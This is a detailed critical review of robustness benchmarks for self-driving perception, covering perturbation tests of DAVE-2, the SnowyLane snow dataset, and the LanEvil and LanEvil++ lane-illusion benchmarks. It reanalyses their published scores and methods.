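Lambertenghi and colleagues also used the perturbations for training. DAVE-2 drove on two new roads with perturbed images while a conventional controller with access to the road's course recorded the correct commands. They trained the model further on these recordings for one round, then tested it on other roads in weather that the Udacity simulator rendered. It completed 8 roads in fog instead of 2, 11 in rain instead of 6, and 11 in snow instead of 5. These counts assume 14 test roads, which fits the published percentages and failure counts, although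 the paper mentions 15.

The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is probably a misprint, because the same table lists seven failures before retraining, which would be a success rate of 50%. The retrained model also did better in clear weather (11 roads instead of 9), and it had been trained on two extra roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on those roads without perturbations, so some of the improvement in bad weather may come from training on the extra roads.

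*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an expanded version of the software behind these tests, with 38 static perturbations and several moving ones. The software can overlay video clips of rain, snow, smoke and glare on successive frames, and it can simulate drops that collect on the lens and slide down it. Three people now set the maximum strength by agreeing on the point at which a driver could no longer tell what to do. For moving effects, the strength level controls transparency. The software counts collisions and lane departures as failures.

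Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 perturbations by their effect on DAVE-2 over 2,450 simulated scenarios. They do not print the ranking, but they use it to guide an automatic search for combinations of road shape, perturbation and strength that make the car fail. They report no retraining. Their program can also confine a perturbation to the pixels the model relies on most, which it finds from the model's internals. Both the search and this option fit the perturbation to the model, as an attacker would, so the resulting failure rates do not measure how often the model would fail in ordinary bad weather.

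### The same filters on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied the filters in a Volkswagen Passat. Of their 72 perturbations, 41 alter camera images and the rest alter data from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. The camera system was a model related to DAVE-2 that outputs only steering. It drove at 20 km/h on a public street in Germany with parked cars and no lane markings, so the experiment tests road following rather than lane detection.

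Each test began at level 5 and moved to lower levels only if the car failed. Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded five kinds of failure: violent steering at the start, turning too little, turning too much, leaving the road on a straight stretch, and collision. Falling snowflakes were the most disruptive, and the car completed the route only at level 1. Blended image regions, false colors, black rectangles and sun glare all caused failures from level 3 upward. An older snow filter, which covers each frame separately, caused no failure even at level 5. A claim that a model withstands "snow" is therefore hard to interpret unless the filter is named.

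Before the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied every filter to a recorded drive and measured how much it changed the steering commands. The size of this change correlated only moderately with failures on the road (rank correlation 0.56). None of the five worst combinations of filter and level in the recording was among the five worst on the road. One filter that keeps mainly fine detail hardly changed the recorded commands, but at level 5 it led to a collision after 96% of the route. Small steering errors can accumulate as a car drives, and testing on separate images doesn't measure this. Lane detectors' F1 scores are also computed on separate images, so they may not predict failures on the road either.

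The road tests did not include simulated rain or fog because the filters that produced them were too slow. A filter had to process each image within 33 milliseconds to keep up with the camera, but the rain filter took about 40 milliseconds on average and the fog filter took 288.

Retraining gave the clearest result. Lambertenghi and colleagues added one randomly perturbed copy of each image to the training set, retrained the model and tested its driving in real adverse conditions, with three runs in each.

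| Runs completed | Original model | Model trained with perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, dry road | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four adverse conditions, completed runs rose from 1 of 12 to 12 of 12. This is better evidence than the simulator experiment because the additional images showed no new roads. Some filters resembled the test conditions, such as raindrops and glare, but the model also improved on a wet road, which no filter imitated. The main limitation is that the model was trained and tested on the same 450-meter street. It may have learned to recognize that street through dirt and glare, which would not help it elsewhere.

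### Rendered snow on country roads

A simulator can put snow on the road itself, where it covers the paint. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) does this in the driving simulator CARLA, using a purpose-built virtual landscape of German country roads with a snow layer of adjustable thickness. The dataset has 80,000 labelled frames with varied cloud and light, 20,000 in summer and 20,000 at each of three snow levels. At the low level the lane markings remain visible, at the medium level snow covers part of the edge lines, and at the high level it hides all paint and asphalt. The paper tests the segmentation models SCNN and RESA and the row-wise model UFLD, all of which detect lane lines. It does not report matching each winter frame to a summer frame of the same place, so the summer frames are not necessarily clean counterparts of the winter ones.

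The scores below are TuSimple accuracy with a tolerance of 5 pixels instead of 20. The images are 1920 pixels wide, compared with 1280 in TuSimple, so the tolerance is six times as strict relative to image width.

| Accuracy | Trained on summer, tested on summer | Trained on summer, low snow | Trained on summer, high snow | Trained on snow, high snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 92% | 56% | 4% | 75% |
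| RESA | 92% | 55% | 4% | 74% |
| UFLD | 82% | 63% | 62% | 64% |

SCNN and RESA lost over a third of their accuracy while the paint was still visible, and nearly all of it once the snow had covered everything. (Gamerdinger and colleagues also give SCNN 4% on all three levels combined. That cannot be right if each level supplies a third of the frames, because low snow alone would contribute about 19 points.)

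UFLD kept most of its accuracy on roads with no visible markings. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that every road in the dataset has two lanes of the same width, so the model can learn this layout in summer and reproduce it in winter. This is useful on such roads, but it is closer to informed guessing than to detection. On a road with a third lane, the model could misplace the lines. The paper does not report an F1 score, which would count misplaced lines as errors.

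German country roads also have standardized white posts along both sides, half a meter outside the edge line. Gamerdinger and colleagues trained object detectors to find the posts, drew a smooth Bézier curve from each post to the next, and moved the curve half a meter inward to get the lane's edge. Moving it another 3.5 meters, the standard lane width, gives the center line. On roads completely covered by snow, and after training on snow, the best camera version reached 74% accuracy in three dimensions, compared with at most 29% for the lane detectors.

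That comparison needs caution because training on snow raised SCNN's accuracy in the image from 56% to 92% on low snow, but lowered its three-dimensional accuracy on the same frames from 47% to 6%. These changes are hard to reconcile, and the method of converting lines from image to road may be at fault. The lane detectors did slightly better overall than the posts on a separate safety score that accounts for speed and viewing distance. The posts stand about 30 meters apart, so the system often detects only the next one.

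The posts also didn't remove the need for winter training data. Two of the camera systems that had learned to find white posts against green summer fields found none against snow. A LiDAR system trained on summer scenes still reached 74% on roads fully covered by snow, because it detects posts by shape and does not need color. Having posts in view did not help the ordinary lane detectors. On high snow, SCNN scored 75% on roads with posts and 85% on roads without them.

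### Unequal severity levels and missing false lines

Level 3 fog and level 3 blur are not equally strong. In the earlier example, fog lowers the detector's score by 16 points on average and motion blur by 6. If the designer had made the current level 3 fog the strongest and spaced five levels up to it, the scores might have been 79, 78, 75, 72 and 68. The average drop from fog would then be 5.6 points, and fog would seem milder than blur for the same detector. Which corruption appears most harmful therefore depends partly on how the designer set the scale. Comparing two detectors on the same corrupted images is safer, but a different scale can still change their ranking if one does better in light fog and the other in dense fog.

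Measuring a corruption's strength by how much it changes the pixels does not solve the problem. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions that changed the pixels more tended, if anything, to do less harm. Fog and brightness alter almost the whole image but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise alters few pixels and is far more damaging. Setting the limit by human judgment, as Leonhard and colleagues do, has a clear meaning, but it measures difficulty for people. Averaging over all levels also relies on arbitrary weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world, yet mPC gives the densest fog the same weight as the lightest.

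A more basic limitation for lane detection is that these filters mostly hide lines and don't add false ones to the road. A detector could score well on all 15 corruptions and still mistake a tar seam for a lane line. The dotted lines in the driving tests come closest to a false marking. DAVE-2 completed 92% of drives with them in Udacity and 80% in Donkey Car, and zigzag lines caused no failures. But the software draws these lines at random across the picture, without fitting them to the road's perspective, and DAVE-2's steering and throttle outputs don't show whether it mistook one for a lane line. Measuring that error requires a lane detector and a misleading feature on the road surface. *LanEvil* builds its illusions this way, also at graded severity levels.

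## Simulated shadows, reflections and road damage in LanEvil and LanEvil++

LanEvil and LanEvil++ add misleading features to a three-dimensional scene before the simulator renders the image, so a crack or shadow follows the perspective of the road and a passing car can cover it. LanEvil, published in 2024, tested five lane detectors. LanEvil++, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026, keeps the same images and adds two detectors, along with video clips and questions for vision-language driving models. These models use images and text to drive or to answer questions about driving scenes.

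### One change per scene

Zhang and colleagues describe a scene by three components: static objects such as the road and fences (S), moving objects such as cars and pedestrians (X), and conditions such as weather and light (C). The camera image is then

image = R(S, X, C),

where R stands for the simulator's rendering. To create an illusion, they change one component in CARLA and render the scene again. The table shows which component each category changes and how many test images it has.

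| Category | What changes | Types of illusion | Clean images | Images with illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Road surface or roadside (S) | Crack, repair, tire marks, guard rail | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Traffic obstruction | Road users (X) | Pedestrian, vehicle, bicycle | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Shadow | Brightness and angle of the light (C) | Streetlight, fence, rail, wire | 2,051 | 6,441 |
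| Reflection | Weather and light (C) | Sunlight, streetlight, vehicle | 4,600 | 17,000 |

Each altered scene is paired with a clean original, but the comparison is less controlled for changes in lighting than for changes in objects. Lowering the sun to lengthen a fence's shadow also dims the scene and moves every other shadow, and these side effects may cause part of the measured drop in performance.

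The benchmark has 94 editable scenes, with nine types of road, nine types of lane line and twelve kinds of weather. A simulated car follows a set route while a camera at its front records images the same size as TuSimple's. Each illusion has one clean drive and up to ten altered ones, each 50 to 300 consecutive frames long. These drives make up the 50,292 test images, of which 14,251 are clean. Another 40,000 images without the designed illusions are used for training.

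Two groups of annotators marked the lane lines in each image, and a third group checked the average of their labels. The labels follow TuSimple's format, according to LanEvil's *Detailed explanation of the dataset*.

As with VIL-100's clips, the number of drives matters more than the number of images. The 2,600 images with road damage come from between 9 and 52 drives, divided among four types of illusion.

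The researchers showed 100 people from their campus 150 simulated and 150 real images for three seconds each and had them rate how natural each looked on a five-point scale. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. This is good evidence that the scenes look natural to people, but a detector may still react to differences in texture that a person overlooks in three seconds.

### How the 14 types mislead

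The shadow types look the most like lane paint. Streetlight poles and fences cast long, thin shadows when the sun is low. At some sun angles, the light that falls between a railing's bars forms bright strips that match lane lines in color and shape. A detector may also mistake the thin shadow of an overhead wire, or the lit strip between two such shadows, for a lane line.

Reflections can hide real lines as well as add false ones. Glare blurs white and dashed lines when a car drives toward the sun, and water left by heavy rain can make them invisible to the camera. At night, streetlights reflect off the road. *LanEvil* uses white and yellow lamps, the most common colors for both streetlights and lane lines, partly to make the illusion more severe. Reflections from the bodies of other vehicles are less directly connected to lane detection, because the main harm described is that they hide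 the vehicles ahead.

"Road damage" covers four different features. Cracks may run along the road, across it or in a mesh. Repairs sometimes leave straight lines that look like markings, and emergency braking leaves tire marks. The category also includes the guard rail, which isn't damage but which a detector can mistake for a lane line and so misplace the edge of the road. A crack across the road seems much less likely to be mistaken for a lane line than a pair of tire marks, yet both count toward the same average.

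Pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles block the view. The clean scenes in this category have no other road users, and the altered scenes have varying numbers of them.

### The evidence from crash records

Zhang and colleagues justify their categories with the FARS and CRSS crash databases in the United States and the Department for Transport's road safety statistics in the United Kingdom. The American and British sources both list shadows, dazzling reflections and obstructed views among the factors that contribute to accidents. Zhang and colleagues combined these records with driving data and OpenPilot's logs to rank the categories by "danger level", and they say they based the design on this analysis.

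The crash records seem more like later support for the 14 types than the reason for choosing them. The 2024 paper already has the same 14 types and cites no crash records, while the researchers consulted the databases in November 2025, according to the references in LanEvil++.

That support is also limited because the three factors cited do not include road damage, and crash records mostly concern human drivers. The sun may blind a driver much as it does a camera, but drivers rarely mistake a shadow for paint and steer along it. The records are therefore reasonable evidence that glare and blocked views are dangerous, but weak evidence about features that look like lane lines.

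### Seven detectors by category

All seven detectors were trained only on the 40,000 clean images. SCNN uses a VGG-16 backbone, and the others use ResNet-18. The two detectors added in 2026 are LaneFormer and CLRNet, both anchor-based. Each cell below gives the clean score, then the average score with illusions across all types and severity levels in the category.

| Accuracy (%) | Road damage | Traffic obstruction | Shadow | Reflection |
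|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78.7 → 76.2 | 75.8 → 73.2 | 86.1 → 79.5 | 78.9 → 71.3 |
| UFLD | 68.5 → 65.9 | 67.6 → 65.6 | 74.0 → 67.7 | 70.9 → 64.5 |
| BezierLaneNet | 75.8 → 73.1 | 74.5 → 71.4 | 78.3 → 68.8 | 75.3 → 69.4 |
| GANet | 89.3 → 85.3 | 84.8 → 80.5 | 93.0 → 83.4 | 89.2 → 79.2 |
| SCNN | 71.9 → 71.1 | 69.7 → 67.2 | 70.3 → 65.4 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| LaneFormer | 90.1 → 87.1 | 87.3 → 83.7 | 93.4 → 86.2 | 89.2 → 81.7 |
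| CLRNet | 88.8 → 86.0 | 85.4 → 82.6 | 91.2 → 85.0 | 87.4 → 80.4 |
| Mean drop, in points | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

| F1 (%) | Road damage | Traffic obstruction | Shadow | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 52.6 → 49.2 | 51.9 → 46.0 | 60.4 → 48.2 | 53.2 → 38.8 |
| UFLD | 24.5 → 21.3 | 31.9 → 28.2 | 36.3 → 26.2 | 30.8 → 20.0 |
| BezierLaneNet | 40.7 → 37.8 | 50.0 → 42.5 | 50.9 → 41.4 | 45.9 → 37.1 |
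| GANet | 84.2 → 79.0 | 80.8 → 70.3 | 89.3 → 73.5 | 83.0 → 65.3 |
| SCNN | 52.9 → 48.7 | 50.5 → 43.6 | 49.4 → 34.9 | 46.9 → 34.7 |
| LaneFormer | 86.6 → 82.1 | 82.9 → 74.7 | 90.2 → 76.4 | 84.7 → 69.5 |
| CLRNet | 85.0 → 80.9 | 80.4 → 72.4 | 88.0 → 74.4 | 82.3 → 67.8 |
| Mean drop, in points | 3.9 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 13.4 |

Every detector loses points in every category, on both scores. Light does far more harm than damage to the road surface.

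Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that shadows and reflections are the two worst categories, but they don't establish which is worse. The researchers call shadows the most disruptive illusion because shadows cause the largest average drop in accuracy. That drop is only a quarter of a point larger than the drop from reflections, and the order reverses without BezierLaneNet, which loses 9.5 points to shadows and 5.9 to reflections. On F1, reflections do more harm on average even with BezierLaneNet included. Five of the seven detectors lose more to reflections than to shadows on either score.

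These scores also do not show whether the illusions hid real lines or created false ones. F1 falls about twice as far as accuracy overall, and only F1 counts false lines, but hiding part of a real line can also widen the gap. A partly covered line can lose enough points to miss the 85% limit, so a small loss of accuracy can count in F1 as both a missed line and a false one. The gap is proportionally widest for traffic obstruction, where F1 falls 2.4 times as far as accuracy, and traffic hides lines without imitating them.

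LanEvil's *Evaluation results of 5 LD models* also reports accuracy and F1 for each of the 14 types. Paired videos on the project's overview page, LanEvil's *Benchmarking the Robustness of Lane Detection to Environmental Illusions*, show GANet's predictions in scenes with and without illusions, but these examples can't replace a count of false lines. A separate count would be the most useful addition, because the benchmark is built around features that resemble lane lines.

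The clean scores of four detectors are surprisingly low. LaneATT has an F1 between 52 and 60 in scenes without illusions, though it scores about 77 on CULane and 97 on TuSimple with a larger backbone. The detectors' training may be part of the reason. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT with a ResNet-34 backbone on CULane and tested it on the LanEvil++ test set. It scored 56.0 without any training on simulated roads and 68.4 after further training on LanEvil++ images. The version in the table, trained only on simulated images, scored 43 with illusions and 54 without.

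The comparison is rough because the backbones differ, but it suggests that LaneATT can do considerably better on these roads than the table shows. Detectors also trained on filmed roads may show different drops too, because their training data includes real shadows and cracks, unlike that of the detectors in the table.

### From level 1 to level 5

Each type of illusion has five severity levels, which vary the light, how much of the view is blocked or how complex the pattern is. Across the seven detectors, accuracy falls by an average of 2.51 points at level 1 and 19.07 points at level 5, while F1 falls by an average of 6.94 and 33.89 points.

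The averages over all levels, 5.27 points of accuracy and 10.49 of F1, are much closer to the level 1 results, and they show that the levels do not count equally. Suppose that levels 2, 3 and 4 did no more harm than level 1. With equal weights, the average drop in F1 would still be

(4 × 6.94 + 33.89) ÷ 5 = 12.3 points,

which is already more than the published average. Unless a middle level does less harm than level 1, level 5 must supply less than a fifth of the images.

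Neither paper estimates how often each level occurs on real roads, so the average reflects the mix of drives in the test set. The results at level 1 show what a faint tire mark does, and those at level 5 are more relevant to someone designing a safety test.

### Averages computed in two ways

Zhang and colleagues also give each detector's average over the four categories. For LaneFormer and CLRNet, this is the plain mean of the category results, but for the five detectors carried over from 2024 it is an average over images, which gives more weight to categories with more images. Averages from the two groups are therefore not comparable.

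The method used for the older detectors is also flawed because it compares averages over different mixtures of scenes. Reflection scenes make up almost half of the images with illusions but only about a third of the clean ones. Even if the illusions had no effect on GANet, its average accuracy would be about half a point higher on the images with illusions, because scenes with high clean scores make up a larger share of them.

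Pooling the images closely reproduces the five published averages only if road damage contributes roughly 900 to 950 images to each set, rather than the 2,600 in the published count. If the evaluation used that few, its road damage results come from fewer than 20 altered drives.

The paper also gives the wrong average clean F1 for CLRNet. It prints 83.40, but the mean of the four categories is 83.90. Correcting this raises CLRNet's drop from 9.5 to 10.0 points.

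The next table applies the plain mean to all seven detectors.

| | Clean F1 | F1 with illusions | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Absolute drop as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFLD | 30.9 | 23.9 | 7.0 | 22.6% | 8.1 |
| BezierLaneNet | 46.9 | 39.7 | 7.2 | 15.3% | 8.5 |
| LaneATT | 54.5 | 45.6 | 9.0 | 16.4% | 10.9 |
| SCNN | 49.9 | 40.5 | 9.4 | 18.9% | 11.5 |
| CLRNet | 83.9 | 73.9 | 10.0 | 11.9% | 9.5 |
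| LaneFormer | 86.1 | 75.7 | 10.4 | 12.1% | 10.4 |
| GANet | 84.3 | 72.0 | 12.3 | 14.6% | 14.6 |

According to the published figures, CLRNet and LaneFormer lose fewer points than LaneATT and SCNN. With one method for all, they lose more than either. The average drop over the seven detectors also shrinks, from 10.5 points to 9.3. (The plain mean is a convention too, since nothing suggests that drivers meet the four categories equally often, but at least it treats the detectors alike.)

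### Absolute and relative drops

UFLD has the smallest absolute drop in the table but the largest relative drop. CLRNet has the smallest relative drop, just below LaneFormer's, but the fifth smallest absolute drop.

A low clean score limits the absolute drop. Suppose an illusion makes every detector miss 15% of the lines it would otherwise find, and F1 falls in proportion. A detector with a clean F1 of 84 would lose 12.6 points, and one with a clean F1 of 31 would lose 4.7, although the illusion affects them equally. The limit becomes severe at level 5, where the average drop of 33.9 points is more than UFLD's whole clean F1 in three of the four categories.

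The absolute drop in this table is largely another measure of clean performance. Across the seven detectors, its rank correlation with clean F1 is 0.93, where 1 means identical orders. The rank correlation between clean F1 and relative drop is −0.79, so detectors with higher clean F1 tend to lose a smaller share of their score. That may reflect real robustness, or detectors that learned the task poorly may also be easier to disturb.

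One way to avoid this problem is to compare only detectors with similar clean scores. CLRNet, GANet and LaneFormer all have a clean F1 between 83.9 and 86.1. Of these, GANet has the largest absolute drop, the largest relative drop and the largest loss of accuracy, so it is the least robust of the three whichever of these measures is used.

By the same approach, none of the middle three is clearly best. BezierLaneNet loses less F1 than LaneATT and SCNN, in both absolute and relative terms, but it loses the most accuracy of the three. SCNN has the smallest drop in accuracy of all seven detectors, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but under shadows it also loses 29% of its clean F1, more than any other detector. Many of its lines evidently stay close to the correct position, but not close enough to count towards F1.

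Comparisons between backbones have the same problem. Both papers report that deeper backbones tend to improve performance and robustness together, as one would expect when the robustness measure depends partly on clean performance.

### Vision-language models and graded answers

To make a dataset for vision-language driving models, Zhang and colleagues cut the simulated drives into 1,596 clips of six frames each, 465 of them clean and 1,131 with illusions. The clips for a road crack, for example, show the car before the crack, on top of it and alongside it. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers for the clips, which people then corrected and selected. The paper gives the total as 41,855 in some places and 48,155 in another. The six kinds of question cover scene description, object recognition, lane recognition, the behavior of other road users, reasoning about motion, and what the car should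 do.

ChatGPT then graded how well each model's answers matched the expected ones. The table shows these "GPT scores" for four open-source models. Omni-L and Omni-Q are both versions of OmniDrive.

| | Clean GPT score | Drop, road damage | Drop, traffic obstruction | Drop, shadow | Drop, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 82.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Dolphins | 64.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
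| Omni-L | 84.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Omni-Q | 85.7 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 79.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Shadows, one of the two worst categories for lane detectors, do the least harm here. Traffic does the most. The paper reports an average drop of 3.51 points for traffic, but the four drops it lists average 3.26. On the "Language score", which combines standard measures of text quality such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, reflections do the most harm and shadows again do the least. Higher severity does more harm, as it does for lane detectors. The GPT score falls by 1.34 points at level 1 and by 9.11 at level 5.

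Zhang and colleagues take the different order of categories as a sign that vision-language models attend to different parts of the image. A simpler explanation is that only one of the six kinds of question is about lane lines. A fence's shadow does not change the right answer to a question about the weather or the car ahead, whereas added pedestrians and vehicles are relevant to several kinds of question.

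Adding a traffic obstruction may change the right answer. A clean clip and its altered counterpart share the same questions and expected answers, so that their scores are directly comparable. This works for a shadow, which does not change the facts of the scene. But if the expected answer describes an empty road and the altered clip has a cyclist on it, a model that correctly reports the cyclist would lose credit. The reviewers may have removed such cases, but the paper does not report how many there were. Until someone checks, the drop in scores for traffic obstruction is hard to interpret.

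It is also unclear whether the models were fine-tuned on any of the test clips. Zhang and colleagues write that LanEvil++ provides only a test set for vision-language models, but also that they fine-tuned the models on LanEvil++. If the fine-tuning did include test clips, the measured drops in performance would probably be too small.

The average drop of about 2 points in GPT score can't be compared with the 5-point drop in lane accuracy, so the smaller number doesn't show that vision-language models are more robust. A point of lane accuracy is 1% of the labelled points, but a point of GPT score has no fixed unit because the score depends on the questions, the expected answers and how generously the grader treats a partly right answer. An answer that describes the weather, traffic and road correctly but puts the lane line in the wrong place could still earn a high grade, although the same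 mistake by a lane detector could steer the car out of its lane.

High grades may also come partly from the wording of the questions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 vision-language models on a benchmark called DriveBench, which includes runs with text and no images. Running LanEvil++ without images would show how much of a score of 80 a model can get from the text alone. If that share is large, an illusion can affect only the rest of the score, so a small drop would not be evidence of robust vision.

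### Two illusions at once

Roads often have more than one of these features, such as tire marks under a fence's shadow. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a small test of all six pairs of categories, with 100 images per pair for GANet and 20 clips per pair for DriveLM. The next table compares GANet's drop in accuracy for each pair with its drops for each category alone in the main test.

| Pair | Drop for the pair | Drops for each category alone |
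|---|---|---|
| Road damage and traffic | 8.6 | 4.0 and 4.2 |
| Road damage and shadow | 9.1 | 4.0 and 9.6 |
| Road damage and reflection | 8.3 | 4.0 and 10.0 |
| Traffic and shadow | 9.4 | 4.2 and 9.6 |
| Traffic and reflection | 8.8 | 4.2 and 10.0 |
| Shadow and reflection | 9.2 | 9.6 and 10.0 |

The pairs of illusions lower GANet's score by 8.9 points on average, compared with 7.5 in the main test, and DriveLM's GPT score by 4.1 points, compared with about 2.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combined illusions are only moderately more harmful than single ones.

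The individual pairs do not fit that conclusion. In five of the six, GANet's accuracy drops less with the pair than with the more harmful category alone. Adding road damage to a reflection is unlikely to make lane lines easier to find, so the scenes in the small test probably differ from those in the main one. GANet's accuracy without illusions also suggests this, since it is 81% to 83% in the small test and 88% in the main one. The illusions in the small test may also have been milder.

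For the remaining pair, road damage and traffic, the combined drop is close to the sum of the two separate drops, but this could be a coincidence because the scenes differ. To measure how illusions combine, researchers would need four versions of each scene: clean, with one illusion, with the other, and with both. This would be straightforward in CARLA because its scenes are editable.

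## Tests of the illusions on real images, driving software and small vehicles

The LanEvil and LanEvil++ scores come from rendered images, so they are relevant to road safety only if the same features also disturb detectors on real roads and the software that steers the vehicle. The benchmarks' creators looked for evidence of this in photographs, in detectors transferred between simulated and filmed images, and in driving tests.

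### Photographs of real illusions

For *LanEvil*, the researchers fixed a camera to a car and drove the same highways and city streets repeatedly, in different weather and at different times of day. They picked 1,400 frames from the video that cover all 14 types of illusion, along with frames of the corresponding normal scenes, and labelled them by hand. They tested one detector, LaneATT with a ResNet-34 backbone, trained on TuSimple. The table compares its losses with those of the LaneATT version in the main simulated test, which has a ResNet-18 backbone and was trained only on simulated images.

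| Drop in accuracy, in points | Road damage | Traffic obstruction | Shadow | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 7.48 | 8.61 | 13.55 | 12.84 |
| Simulated images | 2.43 | 2.66 | 6.59 | 7.59 |

The photographs support the main finding from simulation, that shadows and reflections do more harm than road damage or traffic, though the contrast is weaker. LaneATT lost about three times as much accuracy to reflections as to road damage in simulation, but only 1.7 times as much on photographs.

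They do not settle whether shadows or reflections are worse. LaneATT lost 0.7 points more to shadows on photographs but a point more to reflections in simulation. If each type of illusion has about 100 photographs, there are some 400 of shadows and 300 of reflections. Supposing that accuracy varies between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

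√(25² ÷ 400 + 25² ÷ 300) = 1.9 points,

before any uncertainty in the clean scores.

Because every drop is larger than in simulation, *LanEvil* concludes that the illusions have an even stronger effect on real images. This is doubtful because the two detectors were trained differently. TuSimple contains images of highways in steady light, so training on it prepares a detector poorly for streetlights reflected on a city road at night. Some of the drop attributed to reflections may therefore be due to darkness.

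The selection of images may also have enlarged the drops in accuracy. The researchers do not say how strong an illusion had to be for an image to be included, or whether they chose the images before seeing the detector's output. If they favored striking examples, the images would resemble severity level 5, which does far more harm in simulation than level 1. They also do not report accuracy on clean images, so the relative drop is unknown.

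The researchers also ran a TuSimple-trained LaneATT with the same backbone on the simulated test set, but they published one score for the clean and altered images combined. Reporting separate scores would take little work and allow a fairer comparison, showing whether the same detector's score drops more on real illusions than on simulated ones.

The researchers also drove a real car through a shadow scene with driver assistance switched on, and it steered noticeably off course. The car was unreleased, and a confidentiality agreement prevents them from giving details. They posted a video but don't report the number of runs, any distances or a comparison drive on the same road without the shadow, so the test shows that such an error can happen but not how often.

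### Detectors moved between simulated and filmed roads

People rated the simulated images almost as natural as real ones (3.89 against 3.98 out of 5). Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two vision-language driving models, Dolphins and DriveLM, and got averages of 4.23 and 4.32. The paper labels these figures "ASR" (attack success rate), but they are presumably ratings on the same five-point scale. Neither test measures how a lane detector responds to the images.

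Cross-training gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues used LaneATT with a ResNet-34 backbone and the filmed datasets TuSimple, CULane and LLAMAS. The lane labels in LLAMAS come from maps. The first table shows F1 scores on each filmed test set.

| Filmed test set | Trained on the same filmed dataset | Trained only on simulated images | Loss | Trained on simulated images, then 100 filmed ones | Loss |
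|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 91.56 | 5.21 | 94.23 | 2.54 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 69.32 | 7.36 | 73.98 | 2.70 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 89.15 | 4.59 | 92.58 | 1.16 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the losses as "only a minor 2–5% drop", but that range is too low for the detector trained only on simulated images and doesn't match the results after filmed images are added. The simulation-only detector loses 7.4 points, or almost 10% of its score, on CULane, which includes night scenes and crowded streets. Adding 100 filmed images to the training data recovers between half and three quarters of the loss, leaving a drop of 1.2 to 2.7 points.

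The baseline's origin is also uncertain. Its F1 of 96.77 on TuSimple matches the figure that Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, quote from LaneATT's original paper. A new training run would be unlikely to reproduce that score to two decimals, so Zhang and colleagues probably used the published score or the released model. Differences in training procedure could then account for some of the loss.

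The second table covers the opposite direction, with F1 scores on the simulated test set for detectors trained on footage of real roads, before and after further training on simulated images.

| Original training data | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 48.34 | 62.92 | 14.58 |
| CULane | 55.98 | 68.41 | 12.43 |
| LLAMAS | 58.26 | 66.95 | 8.69 |

The simulated test set seems to be hard for LaneATT however it was trained. The smaller version in the main experiment was trained only on simulated roads, so unfamiliar rendering can hardly explain its score of about 46 on clean and altered images combined. Scores of 48 to 58 may therefore be a less severe failure than they appear next to the same detectors' scores of 77 to 97 on their own test sets.

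The 9 to 15 points gained from further training are therefore a better estimate of the gap between rendered and real images than the whole drop. Even this gain partly reflects other differences, because further training also teaches a detector the camera's position, the road layouts and the labelling rules, which also differ between filmed datasets. Testing the CULane detector on TuSimple would show how much a detector loses from these ordinary changes, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that test.

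The performance reductions that the paper calls minor in this experiment are a separate set of figures, the 0.5 to 1.4 points that the detectors lost on their original filmed test sets after the further training. These small losses are good evidence that adding simulated images to the training does little damage to performance on real roads, but they provide little evidence about whether scores on simulated roads predict scores on real ones.

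Only the tests on photographs address how the illusions themselves affect detectors on real images. The cross-training scores don't measure this, because a detector could do worse on all simulated images even if a shadow lowered its score by the same number of points in simulation as in real images.

### Driving software in simulation

The researchers also ran closed-loop driving tests. In 2024 they tested OpenPilot and Apollo, a self-driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. The 2026 paper leaves out Apollo and adds LMDrive, a vision-language driving model, and two tabletop vehicles. A dash in the table means the researchers reported no figure for that test.

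| System | Tests in each condition | What counts as failure | Failures without illusions | Failures with illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot | 8 cases, 5 runs each | Deviating over 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds | – | 92.31% of frames (road damage) |
| Apollo | 8 cases, 1 run each | Stopping | – | 6 of 8 |
| LMDrive | 8 cases, 5 runs each | Same as OpenPilot | 11.25% | 77.5% |
| JetBot | 4 routes, 10 runs each | Not finishing without a collision | 8 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
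| LIMO | 4 routes, 10 runs each | Not finishing without a collision | 17 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

To test OpenPilot, the researchers chose two types of illusion from each of the four categories. They started the car 5 to 10 meters before the misleading feature, with a speed limit of 45 mph. In a scene with tire marks, the car hit a wall. The eight cases are less than a tenth of the benchmark's 94 scenes, and neither paper explains the choice. If the researchers picked scenes in which detectors had already done badly, the results would overstate the danger of a typical scene.

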